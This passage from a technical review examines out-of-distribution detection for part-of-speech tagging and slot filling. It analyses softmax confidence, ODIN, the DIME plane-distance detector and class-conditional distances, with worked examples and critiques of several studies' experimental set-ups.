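Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they mark the weblog examples as "atypically close to the training distribution". Much of a weblog is ordinary English that could have appeared in a newspaper, so the tagger's mean confidence of 93% on weblogs is not obviously a mistake. The tagger was 96.3% accurate on newswire. If its mean confidence there was about the same, its confidence fell by only about three points on weblogs.

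The tweet annotators used their own set of 25 tags, including tags for hashtags, mentions of other users, web addresses and emoticons. The Penn Treebank has no such categories, so the test on tweets involves some label-set shift as well as domain shift. These tokens may account for a good part of the 80%, but the published results aren't broken down by tag.

The problem with weblogs persisted after 2016 and also occurs outside tagging. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) found background shift particularly challenging, along with familiar sentences whose words they had put in random order.

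### Newswire words with wrong tags were left out

The comparison leaves out newswire words that the tagger labelled wrongly but includes all tweet and weblog words, whether or not their tags are right. The base rates suggest that the study's image tests also left out misclassified in-distribution items, although one sentence in the study describes those tests as using all test images. Noise images make up 51% of the CIFAR-10 test and 57% of the CIFAR-100 test, although both photograph sets have 10,000 test images. That fits a filter which removes about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 21% of the CIFAR-100 images.

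The filter makes sense if the goal is to find trustworthy predictions. A low score on a wrongly tagged newswire word helps someone check doubtful tags, so it would be odd to count it as a false alarm. But a detector meant only to identify OOD inputs should accept that word, because it comes from the familiar source. In use, the detector can't apply the filter because the correct tags are unknown.

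For the tagger, the filter can't have changed the AUROC much. It removed only the 3.7% of newswire words that had wrong tags, and putting them back would move the AUROC for tweets from 80% to somewhere between 77% and 81%. The effect on AUPR could be considerably larger. In a test of 10,000 words with 770 from tweets, the filter would have removed about 350 newswire words, nearly half the number of tweet words. The wrongly tagged newswire words had a mean confidence of 71%, lower than the 81% for tweets, so many of them would be among the first words flagged.

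In the earlier example, a threshold catches 385 of the tweet words with 554 false alarms, a precision of 41%. If all 350 wrongly tagged newswire words also fell below the threshold, adding 350 false alarms, precision would drop to 30%.

### Confidence finds mistakes better than foreign words

The same tagger's confidence was much better at detecting its mistakes than at detecting tweets and weblogs. On newswire alone, it separated wrong tags from right ones with an AUROC of 96%, and its AUPR for detecting errors was 51% against a base rate of 3.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a simpler tagger on 1,000 tweets. It mislabelled 12.6% of the words in its test tweets, and its confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 89%.

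This raises the possibility that the detector was only finding foreign words that the newswire tagger got wrong. Suppose that correctly tagged foreign words looked exactly like correctly tagged newswire words, for an AUROC of 50%, and that wrongly tagged foreign words were as easy to detect as newswire errors, for an AUROC of 96%. If a share $e$ of the foreign words had wrong tags, the overall AUROC would be

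$$50\% + 46\% \cdot e$$

If errors alone explained the results, the tagger would have to mislabel about 24% of the words in weblogs to reach 61%, more than six times its error rate on newswire. It would have to mislabel 65% of the words in tweets to reach 80%. An error rate of 24% seems too high for text so close to the training data, so confidence probably also fell somewhat on weblog words with correct tags. The tweet figure is harder to judge, because many tweet tokens have no correct tag in the newswire scheme. Errors probably explain part of both results, but the study doesn't report the newswire tagger's accuracy on weblogs or tweets.

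One of the study's speech experiments is a more direct example of unfamiliar input causing few extra errors. The network classified short frames of recorded English by speech sound, or phone. Adding background noise such as traffic or restaurant chatter raised its error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 80% across eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese recordings.

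Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second detector, which they call an abnormality module. They trained the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. They then trained the module to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones, using the network's internal representations and the reconstruction. Its average AUROC was 97%, even though the test used kinds of noise that were not in its training data. The representations evidently held information about unfamiliar input that softmax confidence had missed. They didn't try the module on the tagger, so it remained open whether a tagger's representations hold similar information about tweets and weblogs.

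### The blank symbol in speech recognition

Another speech experiment is closer to tagging because the network had to produce a whole sequence of phones. The experiment used connectionist temporal classification, a training method for recordings whose transcripts don't give the time of each sound. The method adds a blank symbol to the set of labels, and the trained network outputs a blank at most time steps, with brief spikes of probability for the phones in between.

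Softmax confidence is of little use here at first, because the network is very confident of the blank at most time steps whatever the recording sounds like. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore ignored the blank's raw score and calculated the softmax over the phones alone:

$$c = \max_{k \neq \text{blank}} \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{blank}} e^{z_j}}$$

Two invented time steps with three phones show why this helps.

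| | Raw score of blank | Raw scores of phones | Confidence with blank | Confidence without blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sound | 10 | 3, 1, 0 | 99.89% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar sound | 10 | 1.2, 1, 0.9 | 99.96% | 39% |

One phone scores clearly higher than the others for the familiar sound, while all phones score about the same for the unfamiliar one. With the blank included, the two sounds get almost the same confidence. The unfamiliar sound's confidence is slightly higher because its weak phone scores take less probability from the blank.

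With the blank left out, the AUROC was between 98% and 100% for eight kinds of background noise, and 85% for Chinese speech. Noise affected this network much more than the frame classifier, more than doubling the distance between its output and the correct phone sequence. No figures have been published with the blank left in, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The part-of-speech tagger didn't have this problem, since none of its 45 tags dominates the way the blank does. In named-entity recognition and slot filling, the O tag does dominate, and it could hide unfamiliar words in the same way. O is harder to ignore than the blank, which stands for no sound at all, because O is the correct label for most words.

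### ODIN and its adaptation to tagging

Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended testing new detectors on several kinds of data, including tweets, because "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well to other architectures and datasets". They also suggested measuring distances, since an example unusually far from others of the same predicted class might be out-of-distribution. Two years later, Lee and colleagues built a detector that used such distances, but they tested it on images. ODIN, which makes two changes to softmax confidence to improve detection, was also tested on images.

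Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide all the raw scores by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$c_T = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T=1$ this is ordinary softmax confidence. With a large $T$, such as 1,000, the exponentials are nearly linear and

$$c_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

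where $\bar z$ is the average of all $K$ raw scores. The ranking then depends on how far the top score lies above the average, whereas ordinary confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top score and its closest rivals. Liang and colleagues give the example of a dog photograph, for which the score for "cat" is also high but the scores for vehicles are much lower.

The same thing should happen with ambiguous words. "Show" can be a noun or a verb, so a tagger may give both tags high scores even in perfectly ordinary text. An invented example with three tags shows the effect:

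| | Raw scores | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with two plausible tags | 10, 9, 0 | 73% | 33.46% |
| Unfamiliar word | 4, 1, 1 | 91% | 33.40% |

Ordinary confidence would flag the familiar word first. At the high temperature the order reverses, although both values are close to one third. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that ODIN scores may no longer be meaningful as confidence values, since they all lie near one divided by the number of classes.

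ODIN's other step changes the input much as Lee and colleagues' detector does, but it shifts each pixel by $\varepsilon$ to raise $c_T$ rather than to shorten a distance. For a small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rise more, which widens the gap between them and the scores of unfamiliar images. Too large a step makes detection worse, probably because the linear approximation no longer holds.

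The share of foreign images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The foreign images were cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. The share fell less on a Wide ResNet, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

ODIN helped much less when the out-of-distribution images resembled the in-distribution ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as out-of-distribution data. ODIN reduced the share of out-of-distribution images wrongly accepted from 84.1% to 81.1% and raised the AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. New classes of photographs differ from a new style of writing, but this result gives little reason to expect a large improvement on weblogs.

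The tuning is also a concern because Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ with 1,000 images from each foreign set and tested on the rest. They report that the choice of foreign images for tuning seems unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless chooses $\varepsilon$ without any foreign data, noting that the original method searched for a new value for every foreign set.

Liang and colleagues named natural language processing as future work, and a 2018 submission on OpenReview, a website for reviewing conference papers, adapted ODIN to word tagging. Temperature scaling works unchanged on a tagger's raw scores, but the input change is as awkward and computationally demanding for words as it is in the distance detector. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, temperature scaling generally contributes more than the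 input change. If that also holds for text, a tagger could get most of ODIN's benefit by running the network once per sentence.

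## A part-of-speech tagger on which class-conditional distance failed

Sjögren and Trygg wanted a detector that they could add to any trained network, including regression networks, which have neither classes nor a softmax. They proposed Distance to Modelled Embedding (DIME), which ignores the labels and measures how far a feature vector lies from a plane that roughly contains the training features. They compared it with softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and several Mahalanobis distances on three image classifiers and a part-of-speech tagger. The class-conditional distance that Lee and colleagues had designed for images failed on the tagger.

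This experiment tested the image detector directly on tokens. But the published description omits some details of the set-up and contradicts itself on others, so it is hard to tell why the detector failed.

### Distance to a plane

DIME assumes that the training features, although they have many dimensions, lie close to a region with far fewer. It approximates that region by a flat plane. To find the plane, one stacks the $n$ training vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ with $p$ columns, and factors the matrix with a singular value decomposition:

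$$\Phi = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_j$, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the training vectors' total squared length along direction $j$. The directions are sorted from largest $\sigma_j$ to smallest. Truncating the decomposition keeps only the first $k$ directions, $V_k$, which span the plane. No other $k$-dimensional plane through the origin has a smaller total squared distance to the training vectors.

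For a new feature vector $z$, the nearest point in the plane is its projection $\hat z$, and the DIME score is the length of what remains:

$$\hat z = V_k V_k^\top z, \qquad \text{DIME}(z) = \lVert z-\hat z\rVert$$

Suppose there are two features and all training vectors lie along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$. The plane is then a line with unit direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The point $(3,1)$ has the coordinate $(3+1)/\sqrt2 = 2.83$ on this line, so it projects to $(2,2)$. The residual is $(1,-1)$, which has length 1.41.

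The point $(20,20)$ lies on the line and scores 0, even if no training vector is near it. DIME therefore misses inputs whose features have extreme values but the usual relationships to one another.

### Distance within the plane

To cover that case, Sjögren and Trygg also define a Mahalanobis distance inside the plane. It uses the $k$ coordinates $t = V_k^\top z$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of the training vectors' coordinates:

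$$D_{\text{within}}(z) = \sqrt{t^\top C^{-1} t}$$

Suppose now that the training vectors in the example are centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 4 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. The table compares the two new scores with the single-Gaussian distance.

| Point | DIME | Within-plane distance | Single-Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| (20, 20) | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
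| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0 | 2.8 |

The single-Gaussian distance combines both kinds of deviation. It divides the residual by its standard deviation of 0.1, squares the result, adds the squared within-plane distance and takes the square root. DIME leaves out the division. If the standard deviation across the diagonal were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the single-Gaussian distance of $(3,1)$ would rise from 14 to 141, while its DIME score would stay at 1.41.

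Sjögren and Trygg tried to combine DIME and the within-plane distance into one score, either by taking their Euclidean norm or by converting both to probabilities and taking the larger, the smaller or the product. None of these combinations helped in preliminary experiments. Replacing the plane with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, did not help either.

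As written, neither formula subtracts the mean of the training features, so the plane passes through the origin and a vector of zeros scores 0 under both. Halving a feature vector also halves both scores, so inputs that activate the network only weakly tend to be scored as in-distribution. Müller and Hein later described a similar problem with the lengths of feature vectors in image networks.

### How many directions to keep

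The rank $k$ is the main setting in DIME. It is the smallest number of directions that accounts for a chosen share $r$ of the total squared length:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sigma_j^2} \ge r$$

If five directions account for 70%, 20%, 7%, 2.5% and 0.5%, a 90% threshold keeps two of them and a 99% threshold keeps four.

Sjögren and Trygg call this share the explained variance, which is accurate only for features with a mean of zero. Suppose the features vary in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and their mean lies 10 units from the origin along the first. The average squared length is then 101 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The first direction accounts for 99% of the total squared length but only half of the variance.

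They tried thresholds of 90%, 95%, 99%, 99.9% and 100%. Across all their experiments, 99% gave the highest median AUPR and the least variation, and they used it for the comparisons with other detectors. A threshold of 100% had the lowest median and very erratic results, which they thought might come from overfitting.

A more basic problem with 100% is that when the training vectors outnumber the features, keeping every direction usually makes the "plane" fill the whole feature space, so every input has a residual of zero, apart from rounding errors. The exception is when the training features are always zero in some direction, for instance because a neuron never activates on training images. The score then shows whether a new image activates that neuron. Whether this helps detect foreign images depends on the network and the images, which could explain the erratic results.

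### The tagger and its foreign tokens

The tagger was a bidirectional LSTM, like that of Hendrycks and Gimpel, but with one layer instead of three. It turned each word into a vector of 128 numbers, and the LSTM layer produced another 128 numbers for the word in its context, which all the distance detectors used as features. Sjögren and Trygg held out 20% of the sentences for testing and used 20% of the rest for validation. They trained for 25 passes through the data. They applied 20% dropout before the output layer so that they could also test Monte Carlo dropout, but found that dropout made the tagger worse.

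The tagger in the 2021 test tagged 89% of the test tokens correctly, compared with 96.3% for the 2016 tagger, so its error rate on familiar text was about three times as high. Hendrycks and Gimpel had left wrongly tagged newswire words out of their comparison. No such filter appears in the description of the 2021 test, so the 11% of familiar tokens that the tagger got wrong probably also made detection by softmax confidence harder.

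One set of foreign tokens came from tweets, and the other from phrases of words picked at random from the treebank's vocabulary. A detector could do fairly well on tweets by reacting to unknown words. The random phrases contain only known words in strange combinations, so there a detector has to rely on how the neighbouring words changed each token's features.

### Results on tokens

DIME and the within-plane distance both reached an AUPR of at least 80% on tweets and reliably detected the random phrases. Softmax confidence reached 66% on tweets, and Monte Carlo dropout also gave fair results. The other three distances did worse than all of these on both sets and, according to Sjögren and Trygg, failed completely on tweets.

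Among those three, the single-Gaussian distance did best on both sets and the plain class-conditional distance did worst. Changing the input to shorten the distance helped a little. Sjögren and Trygg changed the word vectors because, in common software, the layer that looks them up accepts only whole-number word indices. The small gain suggests that this adaptation did not cause the failure. Sjögren and Trygg conclude that "class-centering may hurt performance", even though the tagger is a classifier.

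The single-Gaussian result is odd because that distance combines a rescaled version of what DIME measures with something close to the within-plane distance, and both of those worked on tweets. The rescaling may have made the combination worse. With 128 features, the directions outside the plane can have very small variances, and dividing by them can make meaningless differences large. Ren and colleagues found a related effect in images, where many uninformative directions outweighed the useful ones. If the code follows the printed formula, the within-plane distance is also measured from the origin instead of the mean, so it differs from the single-Gaussian distance in more than the directions it discards.

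Two label-free scores did well but a third failed, so ignoring the labels was not enough. This complicates the conclusion about class centres. Comparing the single-Gaussian and class-conditional distances isolates the effect of class centres better, and in that comparison the centres did make detection worse. But both of those detectors failed on tweets. A stronger test would add class centres to a detector that worked, the within-plane distance.

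The features themselves were usable, since the same distances detected tweets well when applied to whole sentences.

### The same detectors on images

The class-conditional distance failed on some images as well. Sjögren and Trygg trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, but left out sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. They tested it on the missing shoes, handwritten digits, blurred and cropped clothes, and two kinds of random noise. One kind spread pixel values evenly over the whole range, and the other, called Rademacher noise, set every pixel to one of two extreme values.

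Both versions of the class-conditional distance completely missed the noise, even though it looks nothing like clothing to a person. Softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout also missed the Rademacher noise. However, most of the distances detected the missing shoes with AUPRs above 95%.

The digits were harder to detect, with AUPRs from 61% to 73% for most distances. These results look even weaker compared with guessing, which would give an AUPR of about 59% if the test used all the available images. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, and removing three of the ten clothing categories leaves about 7,000 familiar test images.

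On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the foreign sets were noise, blurred images, badly cropped images and photographs of textures. The networks were Wide ResNets, image networks with many channels per layer, which classified 95% and 81% of the familiar test images correctly. The class-conditional versions again detected noise poorly. DIME was usually among the best detectors, but it did worse on blurred and cropped images with the CIFAR-100 network. On such images, softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout were the most consistent, with AUPRs above 83% in every case.

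The choice of layer also mattered. All the distances had their best median result with the second-last block, although the first block was best for cropped images. DIME's results changed least between the last two blocks, which is useful when there is no out-of-distribution data for choosing a layer.

### Averages over all the experiments

Sjögren and Trygg subtracted each detector's AUPR from DIME's in every experiment and averaged the differences. They also applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in favour of DIME outweigh those against it by more than chance would explain.

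| Detector | Average shortfall in AUPR against DIME | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.002 | 0.168 |
| Single-Gaussian distance | 0.055 | 0.557 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.060 | 0.088 |
| Within-plane distance | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| Class-conditional distance | 0.191 | 0.019 |
| Class-conditional with input change | 0.238 | below 0.001 |

Only the two class-conditional versions differ significantly from DIME at the usual 5% level. A strict correction for the six comparisons multiplies each p-value by six. This raises the p-value for the plain class-conditional distance to 0.11, which is no longer significant, but the version with the input change remains significant. The experiments share networks and features, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

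These averages are weak evidence about tagging, because sixteen of the tests were on images, two on tokens and two on whole sentences. The single-Gaussian distance trails DIME by only 0.055 on average, although it failed completely on tweets at the token level. DIME beat the single-Gaussian and within-plane distances by up to 50 percentage points in some experiments, and neither ever beat it by that much.

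The averages also do not show that DIME is better than softmax confidence, the simplest method. Its advantage was 0.060, with a p-value of 0.088. Judging by all the experiments together, DIME was the safer choice among the distance-based methods, and Monte Carlo dropout did just as well but needed thirty times the computation.

### A reduced version of the 2018 detector

Sjögren and Trygg used a single layer and did not fit anything to foreign examples, because they wanted to compare methods that need no foreign data. They list both differences from the original detector as possible reasons for the poor results. The tagger result therefore shows that the distance itself failed on tokens, but it does not show that the full detector would fail.

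The detector lost even though they gave it an advantage. They tried seven sizes for the change to the input and reported the best result for each experiment, but someone without foreign examples could not tell which size was best.

That choice also makes two of the averages hard to reconcile. One of the seven sizes was zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so the best of the seven should never be worse than the plain class-conditional distance if the two are otherwise identical. On tokens, the version with the input change was slightly better. Across all experiments, however, it trailed DIME by 0.238 on average, while the plain version trailed DIME by only 0.191. The two must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they picked the nearest class. The published method picks it by Euclidean distance before changing the input, and uses the Mahalanobis distance for the final score.

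The definition of the covariance matrix raises a more serious doubt. It subtracts a matrix of class centres from the training features and takes the covariance of the result. The text describes every row of that matrix as the centre of the one class under consideration. Subtracting the same vector from every item does not change the covariance, so this reading gives the total covariance $\Sigma_T$. To get the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ of the original detector, each row would have to be the centre of the corresponding item's own class.

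The difference would be large for foreign inputs that fall between classes. In the earlier example with class centres at $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the empty midpoint would lie only 0.97 units from each class instead of 4. The notation may simply be careless, since Sjögren and Trygg thank Kimin Lee, the lead author of the 2018 study, for guidance on implementing the detector.

The number of classes is also unclear. The text mentions 47 tags but gives the tagger a softmax with 20 outputs, which cannot predict them all. The tagger's 89% accuracy does not rule out 20 outputs, because the 20 most common tags cover about 93% of a small sample of the Penn Treebank, according to a count published by the programming-book publisher Packt. The 20 is probably a misprint, but if it is not, the choice of classes for the centres is also unknown.

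### Which part of the treebank they used

Sjögren and Trygg attribute their gain over the 2016 softmax score to more varied training data, presumably the complete Penn Treebank instead of only its Wall Street Journal part. The complete treebank is varied. *Treebank-2* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1995) lists over 1.6 million words of hand-parsed financial news, another million words with part-of-speech tags, and the Brown Corpus, a general collection of American English.

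The details of the tagger suggest a much smaller dataset. NLTK, a Python library for language processing that Sjögren and Trygg used to split the text into tokens, includes a free sample of the treebank with 3,914 sentences. Without the special tokens described below, and ignoring capitalization, the sample has 10,947 distinct words, 45 tags and a longest sentence of 249 words. The tagger had a vocabulary of 10,063 words, 47 tags and a longest training sentence of 271 words.

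The vocabulary size is the best evidence that the data came from the sample and not the complete treebank. The vocabulary was built from the training sentences alone and, as expected, is somewhat smaller than the whole sample's. The complete treebank contains many times more text and would have yielded a much larger vocabulary, unless rare words were discarded, which the paper doesn't mention.

Counting traces could explain both the number of tags and the sentence length. Traces are tokens that the treebank's annotators inserted where a sentence has a gap, for example after "saw" in "the man I saw". NLTK's *Sample usage for tag* includes their tag, -NONE-, among the correct answers in its sample. Adding this tag and one for padding to the other 45 makes 47. Traces also lengthen sentences, which could account for the difference between 249 and 271 words.

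The files listed in NLTK's *Sample usage for corpus* all have names that begin with "wsj", for Wall Street Journal. If these files were the training data, it was less varied than the complete treebank. It was also small. The counts from Packt add up to about 97,000 tokens, of which about 62,000 would remain for training after setting aside the test and validation sentences. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on roughly fifteen times as many in 2016. The explanation based on more diverse training data is then almost certainly wrong.

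The traces could also have affected the detectors. Tweets and newspaper articles outside the treebank contain no traces. If the familiar test sentences kept theirs, a detector might partly have learned to recognise annotated text, and it could then flag an ordinary news story because it has no traces.

### Estimating the base rate

No base rate was published for the 66%, but the sizes of the corpora narrow it down. A fifth of the NLTK sample is about 19,400 tokens. We can estimate the number of tweet tokens from the 2016 test. The Wall Street Journal treebank has 1,049,211 tokens in the version described by UFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, and a tenth of it, minus the wrongly tagged words, is about 101,000. The base rate in that test was 7.7%, so Hendrycks and Gimpel must have used about 8,400 tweet tokens.

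They had set aside another 1,327 tweets to train and validate their tweet tagger. At roughly 15 tokens per tweet, the complete set would have about 28,000 tokens. It isn't known whether Sjögren and Trygg used only the test tweets or all of them, so the table covers both and, for comparison, a test on a fifth of the full Wall Street Journal part. The last column gives the range that the 41% from 2016 converts to at each base rate.

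| Familiar tokens | Tweet tokens | Base rate | The 2016 result at this base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,400 (NLTK sample) | 8,400 | 30% | 55–78% |
| 19,400 (NLTK sample) | 28,000 | 59% | 74–92% |
| 210,000 (full Wall Street Journal part) | 8,400 | 4% | 25–39% |
| 210,000 (full Wall Street Journal part) | 28,000 | 12% | 44–53% |

If the test used the NLTK sample and all the tweets, 66% is only 7 points above random guessing and clearly worse than the 2016 result. If it used only the test tweets, 66% is more than twice the score from random guessing but roughly in line with the 2016 result. Softmax confidence would have improved only if the test had used far more newswire than the sample contains. The apparent 25-point gain therefore probably comes from the mix of tokens in the test.

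The same applies to the claim that DIME and the within-plane distance were the first to reach 80% on tweets in this task. At a base rate of 59%, the 2016 softmax detector might also have reached 80%.

The detectors in the 2021 experiment can still be ranked against each other, because they all scored the same tokens and the base rate was therefore the same for all of them. DIME and the within-plane distance beat softmax confidence on this tagger, while the class-conditional distance failed. The AUPRs cannot show how large these differences would be in a system that receives only an occasional tweet.

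### Padding

Sjögren and Trygg padded every sentence to 271 positions with a meaningless token so that they could process sentences in batches. They excluded this padding when calculating the tagger's accuracy, but don't say whether they also excluded it when fitting the plane, the class centres and the covariance matrices.

Sentences in the NLTK sample average about 25 tokens, so padding would fill 91% of the positions. If those positions entered the single-Gaussian fit, the overall mean would lie close to the features of padding. The score would then largely measure how little a token resembles padding, which has no obvious connection with whether the token is foreign.

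The class-conditional distance would gain an extra class for padding, and a foreign token could look familiar if its features lay near that class's centre. Padding would also dominate the shared covariance matrix. In a bidirectional LSTM, padding features vary because the network carries information from the sentence into the padding after it. The matrix would therefore partly describe how that information fades, which is irrelevant to the variation among verbs or nouns. If the padding features were constant, they would only shrink the matrix by the same factor in every direction, leaving the order of the distances to any given centre unchanged.

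DIME would change, possibly for the better. Suppose that padding and words have feature vectors of similar length and that the plane captures the padding completely. The 1% of squared length outside the plane would then come entirely from the words. Since words make up only 9% of the positions, the plane would leave out about 11% of their squared length. DIME would therefore use a much lower rank than its 99% threshold suggests.

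Padding can't fully explain why class centres did poorly, since the image networks had no padding tokens and the class-conditional distance still missed random noise. But it could have produced much of the difference between the detectors on tweets. Rerunning the tagger with and without the padded positions would settle this with little effort. Sartorius, the authors' company, released a software package called *Distance to Modelled Embedding (DIME)*. It fits the plane to whatever feature matrix the user supplies, so the user has to remove the padded rows first, though the instructions don't mention padding.

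## Unknown slot types in requests to a dialogue system

Distance to class centres failed on a part-of-speech tagger in 2021, but that same year Wu and colleagues found that it detected unknown slot types in requests to dialogue systems better than softmax confidence did. Their benchmark, Novel Slot Detection, tests label-set shift. The requests with unknown slots come from the same datasets as the training requests, so the text's source and style don't change.

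In the request "play is this my world by leo arnaud", the detector should label the album title "is this my world" as NS, for "novel slot". NS has no separate tags for first and later words because the models could hardly distinguish them in a slot they had never learned. The detector has to distinguish the title from known slots and from O, the tag for words outside any slot. If it labels the title O, the system misses what the user wants to hear.

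### Removing slot types from the training data

Wu and colleagues built Snips-NSD and ATIS-NSD from Snips and ATIS by treating 5%, 15% or 30% of the slot types as unknown. They picked these types at random, with probabilities that depended on how many examples each type had, and averaged the results of ten runs. At 15%, 33 of the 39 types in Snips remain known. The six unknown types account for 220 of the 1,790 slot values in the test set and appear in 202 of its 700 requests.

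A training request can contain both known and unknown slots. Wu and colleagues compared three ways to handle such requests. If album titles are the unknown slot type, the Replace strategy keeps the request and labels the title words O, meaning outside any slot. Mask also labels them O but swaps each one for a placeholder, so the model isn't trained on the title. Remove deletes the whole request.

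They used Remove for their main results. At 15% on Snips, it deletes 28.7% of the training requests and raises the share of test words that never occur in training from 5.95% to 8.51%. A detector that reacts to new words therefore gets slightly more help than in the original data.

### Two ways to use the distances

The network uses BERT-large to produce a vector for each token. A bidirectional LSTM processes these vectors, and a conditional random field assigns the slot labels. The conditional random field scores whole sequences of labels, so it can learn, for example, that the label for a later word of an artist's name must follow the label for an earlier one. The detector then replaces the label of every token it classifies as novel with NS.

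One detector flags tokens whose softmax confidence falls below a threshold. The other uses Gaussian discriminant analysis, the model of Gaussian classes behind Lee and colleagues' image detector, but with the ordinary Euclidean distance to each class centre:

$$d_c(z) = \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert$$

This removes the covariance matrix, so a deviation counts equally in every direction. Wu and colleagues tried two rules for turning the distances into a verdict. Under the Minimum rule, a token is novel if even its nearest centre is too far away:

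$$\min_c d_c(z) > \tau$$

The Difference rule compares the farthest centre with the nearest one and flags the token if the gap is small:

$$\max_c d_c(z) - \min_c d_c(z) < \tau$$

Kim and Yoon later applied a similar idea to images in their variance term. The earlier example with class centres at $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$ shows how the two rules differ.

| Point | Nearest distance | Farthest minus nearest |
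|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a class centre | 0 | 8 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 4 | 0 |
| (8, 0), beyond one class | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4), above one class | 4 | 4.9 |

The Minimum rule treats the last three points alike. The Difference rule ranks the midpoint as most likely to be out-of-distribution, but it can't distinguish the point beyond a class from the class centre.

### Distance against softmax confidence

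The table gives the token F1, in per cent, for unknown slots under the Remove strategy. "All slots" means the network learned every known slot as a separate class. "O or slot" means it learned only whether a token belongs to a slot. In the "both" row, a token is flagged only if the softmax confidence of both networks is low.

| Detector | Snips 5% | Snips 15% | Snips 30% | ATIS 5% | ATIS 15% | ATIS 30% |
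|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all slots | 30.50 | 40.02 | 46.91 | 31.16 | 42.29 | 47.64 |
| Softmax, both | 37.55 | 45.32 | 52.10 | 43.48 | 43.13 | 51.87 |
| Minimum, all slots | 46.97 | 53.75 | 55.24 | 45.91 | 46.18 | 52.37 |
| Difference, all slots | 45.99 | 53.02 | 54.55 | 51.54 | 52.24 | 56.59 |
| Softmax, O or slot | 25.16 | 39.50 | 40.38 | 29.63 | 33.89 | 39.17 |
| Minimum, O or slot | 17.08 | 31.10 | 33.78 | 20.96 | 27.26 | 39.83 |
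| Difference, O or slot | 35.83 | 43.99 | 44.13 | 34.21 | 36.30 | 45.64 |

When all slots were treated as classes, both distance rules beat softmax confidence in every column. At 5% on Snips, the Minimum rule reached 46.97%, compared with 30.50% for softmax. On ATIS, the Difference rule reached 51.54%, compared with 31.16% for softmax.

The advantage is smaller against the stronger softmax baseline, which uses both networks. On Snips at 5%, it falls from 16 points to 9. On ATIS, the Minimum rule is only 0.5 to 3 points better than this baseline, so most of the advantage there depends on the Difference rule. Wu and colleagues found that neither rule was consistently better and left the explanation to future work.

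### When the only classes are O and slot

The Minimum rule does badly when the network has only two classes. At 5% on Snips its F1 is 17.08%, compared with 25.16% for softmax confidence, and it scores below softmax in five of the six columns. The Difference rule still beats softmax in all six. The choice of classes can therefore make the nearest-centre distance a worse detector than softmax confidence instead of a better one, but it does not affect every distance-based rule in the same way.

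A likely reason is that the slot class now mixes artists, dates, cities and ratings. Its centre is an average of all of them and may lie where there are no tokens. Ordinary city names could then be as far from the centre as album titles are. The Snips results support this. The Minimum rule's span F1 for known slots was 93.10% with separate slot classes but 61.29% with two classes, so the detector must have overwritten many correct labels with NS. On ATIS, however, span F1 for known slots was still 93.57%, so the detector's errors there must mostly have involved O tokens and missed unknown slots.

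The two-class version also makes novelty hard to define. An album title is a slot, so a network that generalises well should confidently classify it as one. The detector therefore works only to the extent that the network fails to generalise.

The networks differed in their training objectives as well as their centres, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of centres. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning the separate slots gives better features. One could separate the two explanations by calculating just two centres from the features of the network that learned all the slots.

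### Unknown slots that the training data label O

The O tag harmed results far more in the comparison of training strategies. The table gives results for the Minimum rule on Snips, in per cent.

| Strategy | Unknown slots, token F1 at 5% | At 15% | At 30% | Known slots, span F1 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 5.27 | 2.29 | 0.82 | 94.52 |
| Mask | 37.91 | 45.92 | 50.68 | 90.08 |
| Remove | 46.97 | 53.75 | 55.24 | 93.10 |

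Under Replace, the network learns to label album titles as O. Their features presumably move towards the O centre, where the detector would not flag them. This problem can't be seen from the model's accuracy on known slots, which is higher than under the other strategies.

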